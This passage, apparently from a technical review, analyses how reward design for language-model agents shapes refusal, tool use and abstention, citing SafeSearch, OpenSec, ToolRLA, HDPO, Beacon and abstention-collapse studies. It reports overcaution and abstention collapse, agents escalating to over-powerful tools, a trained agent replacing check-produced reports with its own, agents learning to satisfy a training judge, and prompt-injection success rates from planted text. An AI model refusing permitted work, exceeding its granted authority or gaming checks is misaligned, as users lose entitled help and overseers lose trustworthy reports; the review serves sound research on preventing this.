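With the safety check, the model's refusal rate was 28 percentage points higher on harmful tasks and 8 points higher on benign ones. The pairwise judge also raised both rates. These comparisons link the training design to refusal more directly than the before-and-after results do, although each configuration has only one figure per measure. Changing the judge changes the reward, while removing the check changes what the agent writes before acting.

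In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, attacks in the user's prompt succeeded 49% of the time without the check and 42% with it, while attacks in tool output succeeded 24% of the time without it and 33% with it. Their conclusion that removing the check makes attacks more successful therefore holds only for attacks in the user's prompt. The model without the check completed more of the ordinary tasks on Agent Security Bench but did worse on the benign AgentHarm tasks it attempted.

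### Scoring individual searches

Searches can supply the details that a harmful answer needs, though they seem harmless next to deletions. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) compared models with and without a search tool on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% of the requests without search and 27.3% as a search agent.

They then trained the agent by rewarding only correct answers to ordinary questions. Under PPO, the rate of harmful answers rose to 36.3%, which they take as evidence that such training makes the agent more dangerous. But under GRPO the rate fell to 20.0%, so the effect depends on the training method.

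SafeSearch mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests. A correct answer to an ordinary question earns 1. On harmful requests, an unsafe answer earns −1.5, and a safe one earns between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is. A bare refusal earns 1, and a reply with useful safe alternatives earns 3. If every failed attempt at such a reply produces an unsafe answer, attempting one has a higher expected reward than a bare refusal when the chance of success exceeds 0.56.

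A second term scores each search query. A query that the judge rates safe earns 1 point, and an unsafe one loses 3.5, so a search raises the expected score from this term only if it has more than a 78% chance of being rated safe. Each later query counts 10% less than the one before. With PPO, the query scores are multiplied by 0.01 before being added to the final-answer score. An unsafe first query therefore lowers the total by only 0.035 points, while giving a bare refusal instead of useful alternatives lowers it by 2.

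Zhan and colleagues removed parts of this reward in turn. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. They used 300 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses legitimate requests that may sound harmful.

| Training | Harmful answers (StrongREJECT) | Requests that led to a search (StrongREJECT) | Refusals (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | – | 5.4% |
| Correct answers only | 36.3% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
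| Full SafeSearch | 0.2% | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| No query scores | 5.8% | 27.9% | – |
| No helpfulness scores | 1.6% | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Neither | 0.2% | 1.4% | – |

The over-refusal results are consistent with the reward design. Without helpfulness scores, every safe answer earns 4 points, so a refusal scores as high as the best possible reply and carries no risk. The model trained this way refused more than twice as many OR-Bench requests as the model trained with the full reward. This controlled comparison is evidence that rewarding safety without rewarding helpfulness increases over-refusal. Even with the full reward, the trained agent refused more than twice as often as the untrained one. Some of the refusals were mild, though. In one, the agent declined to describe a visual effect that imitates a dangerous chemical reaction but offered safe alternatives.

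The effect of the query scores is harder to explain. Adding them cut searches on StrongREJECT from 27.9% to 4.9% when helpfulness was also scored, but raised searches from 1.4% to 19.9% when it was not. Zhan and colleagues suggest that rewarding only safe final answers encourages flat refusals, while rewarding safe queries encourages the agent to search. The drop to 4.9% is large for a term with so little weight. Each figure comes from three runs, but these seem to repeat the test and not the training, since untrained models have them too. Part of the difference could therefore come from chance variation between training runs.

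Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall compared with an agent trained on correct answers only. It stayed at 54.9% on TriviaQA and rose slightly on two harder sets. Blocking the unsafe queries of the agent trained on correct answers only was much less effective, lowering harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%.

The main safety result, a reduction of more than 90% in harmful answers from the 7B model, was measured with the same judge that supplied the training reward. When Zhan and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the reduction was between 79% and 85%. On WildTeaming, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 15.7% of answers harmful, compared with 1.9% under the training judge. The agent had probably learned partly to satisfy the training judge rather than to be safe, though most of the improvement remained under the new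 judge.

### Damaging steps in legitimate tasks

Rewarding an agent for refusing harmful requests may have little effect on how it does permitted work. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three of the six had more authority than the task needed, such as access to a whole workspace for a question about a calendar. Six of the models used one of these three in more than 30% of the tasks while suitable narrower tools were still available.

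This got worse when the narrow tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose an over-powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. A reward for recovering from failed calls could strengthen this habit if it counts any tool that works as a recovery. The same team trained models to prefer a narrow tool when it is sufficient and to escalate only when necessary. They report that this greatly reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools while preserving general abilities. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) builds a similar aim directly into the reward, which accounts for measured task success, prohibited attempts and excess authority.

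Other designs penalize the agent for skipping a precaution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines one for an office assistant. The agent receives −1 for trying to permanently delete a file, and the software blocks the action. The penalty is 0.2 for sending a draft without showing it to the user and 0.15 for making an irreversible change without announcing it. These smaller penalties apply even when the action is right, so they don't depend on the agent's chance of success. If showing a draft reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.2, the agent should show every draft, including those it is certain about.

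Permission can also change whether a call is unsafe. In one example from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a trained agent allowed one account for an outside service made 9 authorised requests and completed 71% of the work. With permission for a second account, the same agent made 17 requests and completed all of it. Penalising use of the second account regardless of permission would have prevented the better result.

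In another example from the same paper, before training on the task, an agent repaired some software components, ran the required checks and stopped. After training, it did the same work but then replaced the passing reports with ones it wrote itself, although the rules required the checks to produce them. The new reports were accurate and the components worked, so a reward based only on the final state would not have penalized the violation.

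### Payoffs for a security responder

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) assigns explicit rewards to right actions and penalties to wrong ones. An agent has 15 steps to investigate a simulated cyberattack, during which it can isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. The attacker keeps advancing while the agent reads logs and emails, some of which contain planted instructions.

| Event | Reward |
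|---|---|
| Correct field when identifying the attack | +1 |
| Field left unknown | −0.5 |
| Correct containment action | +1 |
| Wrong containment action | −0.5, up to a cap for each category |
| Tool call with details found only in planted text the agent has read | −2 |
| Each step taken | −0.1 |
| Failing to contain the attack | 0 |

Barnes intends wrong containment to be penalized more than inaction, since isolating the wrong server can take a working service offline. The rewards and penalties still allow fairly bold action. Without the per-step penalty, containing a suspected threat raises the expected reward when the threat has more than a one-in-three chance of being real. Counting the penalty for one extra step raises that threshold to 0.4. Once the agent reaches the cap on wrong actions in a category, further mistakes there incur only the step penalty, and the threshold drops to 0.1.

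If one log query settles whether a computer is compromised, checking first raises the agent's expected reward, despite the 0.1 deduction for the query, whenever the chance of compromise is between 0.1 and 0.8. The −2 penalty applies only when the agent acts on planted text, not when it reads it, because a security analyst has to read suspicious emails.

Barnes tested four frontier models on 40 incidents each without training them on this reward. The last column is the share of incidents with at least one wrong action, counting only incidents in which the model acted.

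| Model | Average reward | Incidents with any containment action | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, if it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against harmless targets. Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made wrong moves in fewer incidents. Much of the difference in wrong moves comes from Sonnet 4.5 acting in fewer incidents, since the models are closer together in the last column. Sonnet 4.5 also earned the lowest reward, so training on this reward could encourage more containment, including wrong containment. Barnes warns that total reward alone is not enough to judge whether an agent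 is ready for use.

Barnes trained one smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the four parts of the reward. It acted in 75% of incidents, took a wrong action in 70% and correctly contained a threat in 47.5%. It acted on planted text in 37.5% and submitted a final report in only 25%. Barnes considers the results preliminary and suggests that the low number of reports points to a problem with the reward. He compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5 but gives no results for Qwen3-4B before training, and he didn't vary the penalties, so the experiment can't show whether the reward made the model more or less careful.

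## How separate reward terms are combined

The OpenSec reward adds points for right actions and subtracts points for wrong ones, and many of the other designs also sum several terms. Each term can be reasonable by itself, but training optimizes the sum, which can be positive when the agent breaks a rule or negative on average when it works properly.

### Two rewards that backfire

Suppose a calendar assistant earns 1 for finishing a task and loses 0.5 for breaking a rule. It has to cancel a meeting, but the only way to do so is through an administrator account it has no permission to use. Using the account earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while stopping and telling the user earns 0, so the assistant does better by breaking the rule even if the checker catches it every time. If there were also a permitted route, taking it would earn more on average than using the account only if it had more than a 50%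 chance of working.

The developer might respond by raising the penalty to 10, which solves the problem if the checker is perfect. But if the checker is a language model that wrongly flags 12% of proper calls, a proper call that finishes the task has an expected reward of 1 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.2, which is less than the 0 the agent earns by declining. For a task the agent always finishes, declining earns more once the checker wrongly flags more than 10% of proper calls. This threshold is lower for tasks the agent sometimes fails, and it falls to 6% when the agent has a 60% chance of finishing.

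The checker's average error rate can also hide which tasks the agent will give up. Suppose one call in five is a deletion, and the checker wrongly flags 40% of deletions but only 5% of other calls. The overall rate is again 12%, but the expected reward is −3 for a proper deletion and +0.5 for any other proper call. The agent would therefore keep reading the calendar but refuse to delete anything from it.

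Under GRPO, a checker that wrongly flags a single attempt can reverse the training signal for a needless refusal. If three of four attempts finish the task properly and one needlessly refuses, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the refusal gets an advantage of −1.73. If the checker wrongly flags one of the proper attempts, that attempt's reward drops to −9 and lowers the group's mean to −1.75. The refusal then gets an advantage of +0.42, so training reinforces it.

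Both examples use a penalty outside the workable range. If the checker catches a share *d* of violations and wrongly flags a share *e* of proper calls, the penalty must exceed 1/*d* to discourage violations and stay below 1/*e* to avoid discouraging proper calls. With *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.12, any penalty between about 1.1 and 8.3 works. If the checker flags proper calls as often as violations, no penalty works.

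### Adding or multiplying

A developer can also multiply the terms, so that one failed condition removes the whole reward. The table compares the two approaches using the same checker. The middle column covers a task the agent can finish only by breaking the rule.

| Reward | Proper call | Violation | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing, minus 0.5 if flagged | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 for finishing, minus 5 if flagged | 0.40 | −3.50 | 0 |
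| 1 for finishing, minus 10 if flagged | −0.20 | −8.00 | 0 |
| 1 for finishing, multiplied by 0 if flagged | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0 |

Multiplying the terms keeps proper calls worthwhile even when the checker wrongly flags some of them. But it can't push the reward for a violation below the reward for declining, so the agent can still expect to gain from a violation whenever the checker might miss it. Multiplying suits conditions such as rewarding fewer tool calls only when the answer is right, as OTC does. It is a poor fit for destructive actions, which should score lower than doing nothing.

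A third approach computes a separate advantage for each reward term. MOSAIC uses a pairwise judge, which avoids the need to assign a numerical value to each kind of harm or help.

### A product inside a sum

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, uses both addition and multiplication to train a financial assistant for investment advisers. The assistant looks up portfolios, funds and market data with 20 tools. It must not guarantee returns or recommend individual stocks. The reward is

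*R* = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

The terms have no separate weights, so their ranges determine how much each one counts.

| Term | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 or 1 | Whether the output has a valid structure |
| Correctness | 0 to 1 | Valid tool names × share of required tools called × accuracy of the parameters |
| Efficiency | 0 to 1 | Full marks for the fewest steps possible, falling to 0 at twice that number |
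| Compliance | −10 or 0 | −10 if a checker finds a violation |

Suppose a request needs two tools. The agent calls one of them with perfect parameters and also tries to call a tool that doesn't exist. The three parts of correctness score 0, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.5, but their product is 0, so when the scores are multiplied, accurate parameters can't make up for an invented tool.

Multiplying reward terms also makes the reward more vulnerable to a faulty check. Liu reports that a renamed data field in one of the company's systems once caused accuracy scores of zero for two days. During that time, even a perfect call would have earned no credit for correctness under the multiplied reward.

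The product affects only the correctness term, so a refusal can still score well. Taken literally, the formula gives an agent that makes no calls 1 point for efficiency and 1 for format, if its reply has a valid structure. A perfect attempt earns 3 points, 1 more than refusing, so with a penalty of 10 the break-even rate for false flags is again 10%. At a false-flag rate of 5%, an otherwise perfect attempt needs an average correctness above 0.5 to score higher than refusing. Liu doesn't say how often the checker flags compliant answers.

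The penalty of 10 is meant to put compliance ahead of everything else. An otherwise perfect attempt that breaks a rule earns −7, less than any compliant attempt. Liu found that a penalty of 5 was too small and that 20 worked no better than 10, but gives no figures. Yet a penalty of 5 would also produce the intended ranking, since the best attempt that breaks a rule would earn −2. The larger penalty may help when the checker misses violations.

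GRPO limits the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four earn 3, three earn 2, and one would have earned 3 but breaks a rule. With a penalty of 5, the violation has an advantage of −2.53. Doubling the penalty lowers that only to −2.62. It also halves the difference in advantage between the compliant attempts that earn 3 and those that earn 2, from 0.63 to 0.31, so the model learns less from that group about using its tools well.

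Liu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several versions of the reward and tested each on 500 requests from advisers.

| Training | Tasks completed | Tool-call error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68% | 38% |
| Success-or-failure reward | 82% | 21% |
| Full ToolRLA reward | 88% | 15% |
| Parts of correctness added, not multiplied | 80% | 22% |
| No efficiency term | 85% | 17% |
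| No compliance penalty | 87% | 15% |
| Full reward, then preference training | 91% | 14% |

Replacing the product of the reward terms with their sum lowered task completion by 8 percentage points, or 40 of the 500 requests. The summed version did no better than the plain success-or-failure reward, so the finer scoring helped only when Liu multiplied the terms. These are single figures from a private test set, with no measure of variation between training runs.

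Removing the compliance penalty changed completion by only one point, so there is no sign that the penalty made the model give up legitimate tasks. It is also unclear whether the penalty prevented many violations. Liu says violations rose without it but doesn't give the rate. The version with summed correctness kept the penalty and had a violation rate of 6.2%, barely below the 6.5% under the success-or-failure reward.

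The complete system had a violation rate of 0.8%, and most of the improvement seems to come from the final stage, preference training on 2,038 pairs of responses that compliance officers had compared. The pairs covered statements that the automatic checker let through, such as a remark that a client who had withdrawn $500,000 might be "losing confidence in the market".

The only over-refusal figures also come from that stage. The first version over-refused 8% of the time. Liu then added about 300 pairs in which the better response was helpful and the worse one overcautious, and strengthened the setting that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Over-refusal fell to 1.5%, but Liu made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown. There is no over-refusal figure for the reinforcement learning stage, so the effect of the −10 penalty on refusal is untested.

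### Separate signals for accuracy and economy

Adding rewards together before GRPO compares attempts can erase differences between the attempts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one attempt earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second attempt earns both rewards, the advantages are the same. NVIDIA's GDPO method instead computes an advantage for each reward and then adds them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

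They compared GDPO with GRPO using ToolRL's format and correctness rewards, with five training runs per method. Mean accuracy over three groups of BFCL tasks was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 39.2% and 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one. These gains are small, but the repeated runs make them more credible than a single run of each method would.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing a term's weight doesn't reliably change its priority. They trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. The models learned to keep their responses short, the easier goal, within about 100 steps, while their accuracy dipped. Cutting the weight on length to three quarters or a half made little difference. Rewarding responses for staying within the limit only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter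 model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of responses over the limit grew from 0.2% to 12.3%. Declining a task is also easier than completing it, so a reward for caution could dominate training in the same way, even with a modest weight.

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) use Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO) to train Metis, an Alibaba agent that answers questions about images and can run Python or search for text and images. They argue that no single penalty for tool calls works well in a summed reward. A strong penalty suppresses calls the agent needs, while a weak one has little effect next to the larger reward differences between right and wrong answers.

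HDPO gives each attempt two scores:

accuracy = 0.9 × (correct answer) + 0.1 × (valid format)

economy = 1 / (*T* + 1) if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

where *T* is the number of tool calls. The accuracy advantage compares all the attempts at a question. The economy advantage compares only the correct ones and is zero if there are fewer than two. The two training losses then have weights of 1 and 0.15.

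The table shows the advantages for four validly formatted attempts. The first two columns use the sum of the accuracy and economy scores for every attempt, right or wrong. The last column combines HDPO's two advantages using its loss weights.

| Attempt | Sum, economy weight 1 | Sum, economy weight 0.05 | HDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | +1.72 | +1.04 | +1.15 |
| Correct, four calls | −0.40 | +0.95 | +0.85 |
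| Wrong, no calls (two attempts) | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With the heavy weight, training discourages a correct answer because it took four tool calls. With the light weight, the two correct attempts get almost the same advantage. HDPO reinforces both, but reinforces the one without calls clearly more.

Much of the benefit in this example comes from giving the economy score only to correct answers, which doesn't require separate advantages. Doing this in the summed reward with the heavy weight would raise the four-call attempt's advantage from −0.40 to +0.44.

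Even a weak penalty can be effective. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, calls fell sharply under a penalty of only 0.05 per call. GRPO magnifies even a tiny penalty on questions that every attempt gets right. HDPO reduces this effect. When correct attempts split evenly between a lower and a higher number of calls, its efficiency signal is ±0.15, whereas a summed reward would give ±1. HDPO still magnifies small differences, though, because answers with nine and ten calls get the same ±0.15 as answers with none and four.

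Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with four economy weights. The last column is the mean of the five test scores they report.

| Economy weight | V\* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
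| 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 | 75.8 |

A modest economy weight improved accuracy, but raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered all five scores and removed most of the average gain. Yan and colleagues suggest that the higher weight made the agent too reluctant to use its tools. They don't report how many tool calls the agent made at each of the four weights, so the results can't confirm this. The method was supposed to make the trade-off less fragile, but it is still sensitive to the weight. The ablation also doesn't test a version that adds the penalty to the accuracy reward, so it shows that an economy term can help but not that keeping the two separate works better.

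Yan and colleagues' best-known result is a fall from 98% to 2%, but it isn't clear that this is a fall in redundant calls. They describe it that way in their introduction, where they compare Metis with standard GRPO. In the abstract, they apply the same numbers to tool invocations in general, and on the project's code page they write "98% → 2% Tool Calls". They don't say which test the figures come from, how they identified a redundant call or what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of questions on which the agent used any tool, the drop could include useful calls. The improved test scores suggest that losing calls did little harm overall, but don't establish that the missing calls were redundant.

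### Different rules for harmful and benign requests

A developer who knows which training requests are harmful can score them differently from the rest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* with a method called Beacon, which trains models that write out their reasoning before answering. They built Beacon for written responses, not tool calls.

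A reward model scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty. On a harmful prompt, only the safety score counts. On a benign prompt, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the mean of all three scores. In both cases, a response with an invalid format receives no reward.

Suppose a model refuses a benign request and scores 1 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty. A reward for safety alone would give the refusal a reward of 1. The minimum rule takes the lower of the safety score and the mean of all three scores, so the refusal gets 0.6, while an answer that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. The rule also means that a high usefulness score can't make up for a low safety score, because no response can earn more than its safety score.

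Reward model errors can still favour refusal. If a helpful answer to an alarming but legitimate question scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for the other two terms, it earns 0.5, which is less than the refusal earns.

Beacon adds a second protection against over-refusal, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its behaviour before safety training. It applies to benign prompts only, so it doesn't hold back changes on harmful ones. (The underlying GRPO objective also has an ordinary KL penalty on all prompts.)

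Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal on the safe prompts in XSTest, a set designed to reveal exaggerated caution. The table also gives the rate of harmful responses to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Each cell gives the model's rates before training, after GRPO and after Beacon.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% / 0.8% / 1.2% | 38.2% / 32.6% / 3.2% |
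| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% / 2.0% / 1.2% | 35.1% / 27.7% / 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% / 6.4% / 0.4% | 57.0% / 31.9% / 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% / 25.6% / 0.4% | 52.3% / 18.8% / 20.9% |

GRPO barely changed over-refusal in the Qwen models but raised it to 25.6% in one DeepSeek model. Beacon kept it at 1.2% or lower in all four models. However, the larger DeepSeek model gave slightly fewer harmful responses on HarmBench with GRPO than with Beacon.

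Beacon also imitates safe example answers on harmful prompts and discards some of the less informative attempts, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. An ablation on Qwen3-8B comes closer to isolating it. With imitation and discarding but without the two protections against over-refusal, the KL penalty and the category-aware reward, the model refused 14.4% of safe prompts. Adding only the KL penalty reduced this to 7.8%, adding only the category-aware reward reduced it to 6.6%, and adding both reduced it to 1.2%.

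The 14.4% figure is less certain because it is inconsistent with the reported average safety error. For the full method, that average is 1.88%, the mean of three harmful-response rates and the XSTest refusal rate. A 14.4% refusal rate would alone add 3.6 points to this mean, but Chen and colleagues report an average of only 2.36% for the version with that refusal rate. Either the ablation calculates some averages differently or one of the numbers is wrong.

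A developer would need to test an agent further before relying on the same reward. XSTest doesn't measure whether a model finishes a legitimate task with its tools, and Nawal and colleagues found that a model can write a refusal and still make the harmful tool call.

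## Why training can drift into declining everything

Training can miss a sensible balance between acting and declining even when the reward favours it. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and declining scores 0, an ideal agent acts whenever its chance of success exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Che and colleagues show that a model trained on this rule can learn to decline almost everything, including questions it would nearly always get right. The evidence for this failure, called abstention collapse, comes from question answering, not from tool-calling agents.

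### How a rising reward can hide the collapse

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering 20 of them correctly and a 25% chance on the other 80. With λ = 4.5, it should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.725 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.125.

| Behaviour | Points from easy questions | Points from hard questions | Total |
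|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | +14.5 | −250 | −235.5 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | +14.5 | 0 | +14.5 |

If the model can't yet tell hard questions from easy ones, becoming less willing to answer either kind raises its reward, because the penalties it avoids on the hard questions far outweigh the reward it loses on the easy ones. A developer watching the average reward would see it climb from −2.36 per question towards 0. Reaching 0 would be 94% of the possible improvement, but coverage, the share of questions the model answers, would have fallen to zero.

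Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse:

- Answering every question loses reward on average. Here the model's average chance of being right is 39%, well below the 82% threshold.
- The questions share a bounded readout, meaning that the model decides whether to answer from a common internal signal with a limited range. Pushing down the tendency to answer hard questions then also pushes it down on easy ones.
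- Declining is a separate action during training, so the model either answers or declines.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the class of models analysed. For example, if training could learn a separate tendency to answer for each question, it would settle close to the ideal rule.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't pull the model back

A developer might expect a KL penalty to keep a model that used to answer most questions from falling silent. Che and colleagues show why it doesn't. Let *v* be the model's tendency to answer, measured in log-odds, and *σ*(*v*) the resulting probability of answering. If *q* is the chance that an answer is right, changing *v* changes the expected reward at the rate

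*σ*′(*v*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ]

and changes the KL divergence, the quantity that the penalty charges for, at the rate

*σ*′(*v*) × (*v* − *v*₀)

where *v*₀ is the tendency before training. The shared factor *σ*′(*v*) is the probability of answering multiplied by the probability of declining. For a model that answers 88% of the time it is 0.106, and for one that answers 0.1% of the time it is 0.001. The learning signal and the pull back towards the original behaviour both carry this factor, so they fade together as answers become rare.

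The KL penalty's pull is also weak relative to the reward. With a typical penalty weight of 0.001, a model that has gone from answering 88% of questions to 0.1% has a weighted (*v* − *v*₀) term of about 0.009, while the average loss from answering in the example is 2.36. Even if a model that began at 88% stopped answering entirely, its KL divergence would be only 2.12, which would reduce its reward by 0.002 points after weighting.

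The standard KL penalty stays bounded as the probability of answering approaches zero. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, has the same weakness, because the model can lose only a limited amount of bonus by always declining. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit and keep the model answering at least occasionally.

In the theory, the remaining average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. The model can eventually recover, because its occasional answers still teach it to favour the easy questions. But that preference grows only with the logarithm of *t*, so recovery may come long after a normal training run would have ended.

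### How GRPO erases the penalty

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If one of eight attempts answers and the other seven decline, the seven earn 0 and the answer earns 1 or −λ. The division removes the size of the answer's reward and leaves only its sign.

| The one answer is | λ | Advantage of the answer | Advantage of each abstention |
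|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or 4.5 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Wrong | 4.5 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

The 2.65 is √7, where 7 is the group size minus one. For a question the model gets right with probability *q*, the average push on a lone answer is 2.65 × (2*q* − 1), which is positive whenever *q* exceeds 0.5. A developer who chose λ = 4.5 to set a threshold of 0.82 gets a threshold of 0.5 instead.

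This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. If two attempts answer, one correctly and one incorrectly, the size of the penalty affects the advantages again. They are +2.00 and −2.00 with λ = 1, but +0.92 and −2.59 with λ = 4.5. On a question with a 70% chance of success, training with λ = 4.5 would discourage answering while answers are common and encourage it once they are rare. If each question has its own setting, the answer rate settles at a level that depends on the group size, and the model keeps giving some answers the developer meant it to withhold.

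The lower threshold doesn't prevent collapse in the 100-question example, because the average chance of success, 39%, is still below 50%. Once the model answers only one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so they give no training signal. DAPO discards such groups and samples more, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's expected effect per attempt generated. Resampling also weakens any KL penalty per attempt, because each training step needs many more attempts.

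### Collapse in trained language models

Che and colleagues checked the GRPO results by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter decision rule on signals from a frozen language model. As predicted, the size of the penalty made no difference when answers were rare. GRPO's behaviour changed at a particular answer rate, and raising the group size from 64 to 256 shifted that rate by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

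The experiments on full language models used RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so they test the collapse without GRPO's distortion. The training questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. The model got about 80% of these questions right 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. It had to begin each response with a symbol for either answering or declining.

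They then tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 high-accuracy questions kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, and after 8,000 steps it was at most 0.002%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

Che and colleagues identified the cause of the silence with a paired run that removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy training questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random choices. The median probability of answering stayed at 100% in all three runs. In the collapsed models, the training signal had fallen to zero from the reward and almost to zero from the KL penalty, while the paired model still had a large reward signal. This is unusually direct evidence that penalizing a model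 on questions it can't answer can also stop it from answering questions it can.

In the single run at 7 billion parameters, the model was already cautious at the start, with a median answer probability of 56% on its high-accuracy questions. The model collapsed within ten steps, and its median stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. Sometime between steps 6,300 and 7,950, the median recovered to 100%, but the mean reached only 65%, so the model was still declining many questions it knew. The paired model never collapsed.

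Both models belong to one family, and Che and colleagues designed the training mix so that a model that answered everything would lose reward. They also forced the models to make a yes-or-no decision at the first word. A model that refuses in its own words, perhaps after some reasoning, might behave differently.

Public leaderboards can't be used to tell whether a model meets the first condition, because they don't measure how often it would be right on the questions it declines. Che and colleagues use a leaderboard to judge which way training would push a model at first. AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark, scores answers +1, −1 or 0. Of the more than 36 frontier models with results at its launch in 2025, only three scored above zero. If a model declines whenever its confidence is below a fixed level, a negative score implies that training with this scoring would at first make it decline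 more often. Models released since may score higher, and a developer can choose easier training questions.

### Early collapse with ordinary rewards

Even a modest penalty can lead a model to decline every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on Natural Questions, using rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Abstentions rose quickly while accuracy fell. With 64 questions per training batch, the model came to abstain on every question and stopped learning. Batches of 128 and 256 also lowered accuracy early in training, but less severely.

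Gao and colleagues trace the drift to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If six attempts are wrong and two decline, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers get −0.58. Nothing in the group shows the model that a right answer was possible. When they sampled the original models, most of the groups that could teach a model anything about declining were of this kind.

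The first condition of the collapse theory also seems to hold here. Before training, Llama was right on 41% of the test questions it attempted, below the 50% threshold that these rewards set. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right on only 34% of its attempts and became the more cautious of the two after training. Each cell below gives the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers on the Natural Questions test set.

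| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% / 6% / 55% | 23% / 33% / 45% |
| 1 for a right answer, otherwise 0 | 56% / 0% / 44% | 37% / 0% / 63% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 35% / 54% / 12% | 12% / 83% / 5% |
| KARL | 43% / 41% / 17% | 26% / 50% / 24% |

Even without a full collapse, Qwen lost nearly half its right answers under the +1, 0, −1 reward. Although the training used only factual questions, the caution also spread to other kinds of task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, the Llama model went from declining 2% of questions to 28%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%.

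### Changing what "I don't know" earns

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, directly varied the reward for declining. They trained two small models with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The table shows their results alongside the action threshold each reward implies.

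| Reward for declining | Action threshold | Granite 2B: right / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 0% | 61% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 7% | 60% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 78% | 56% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48% / 41% |

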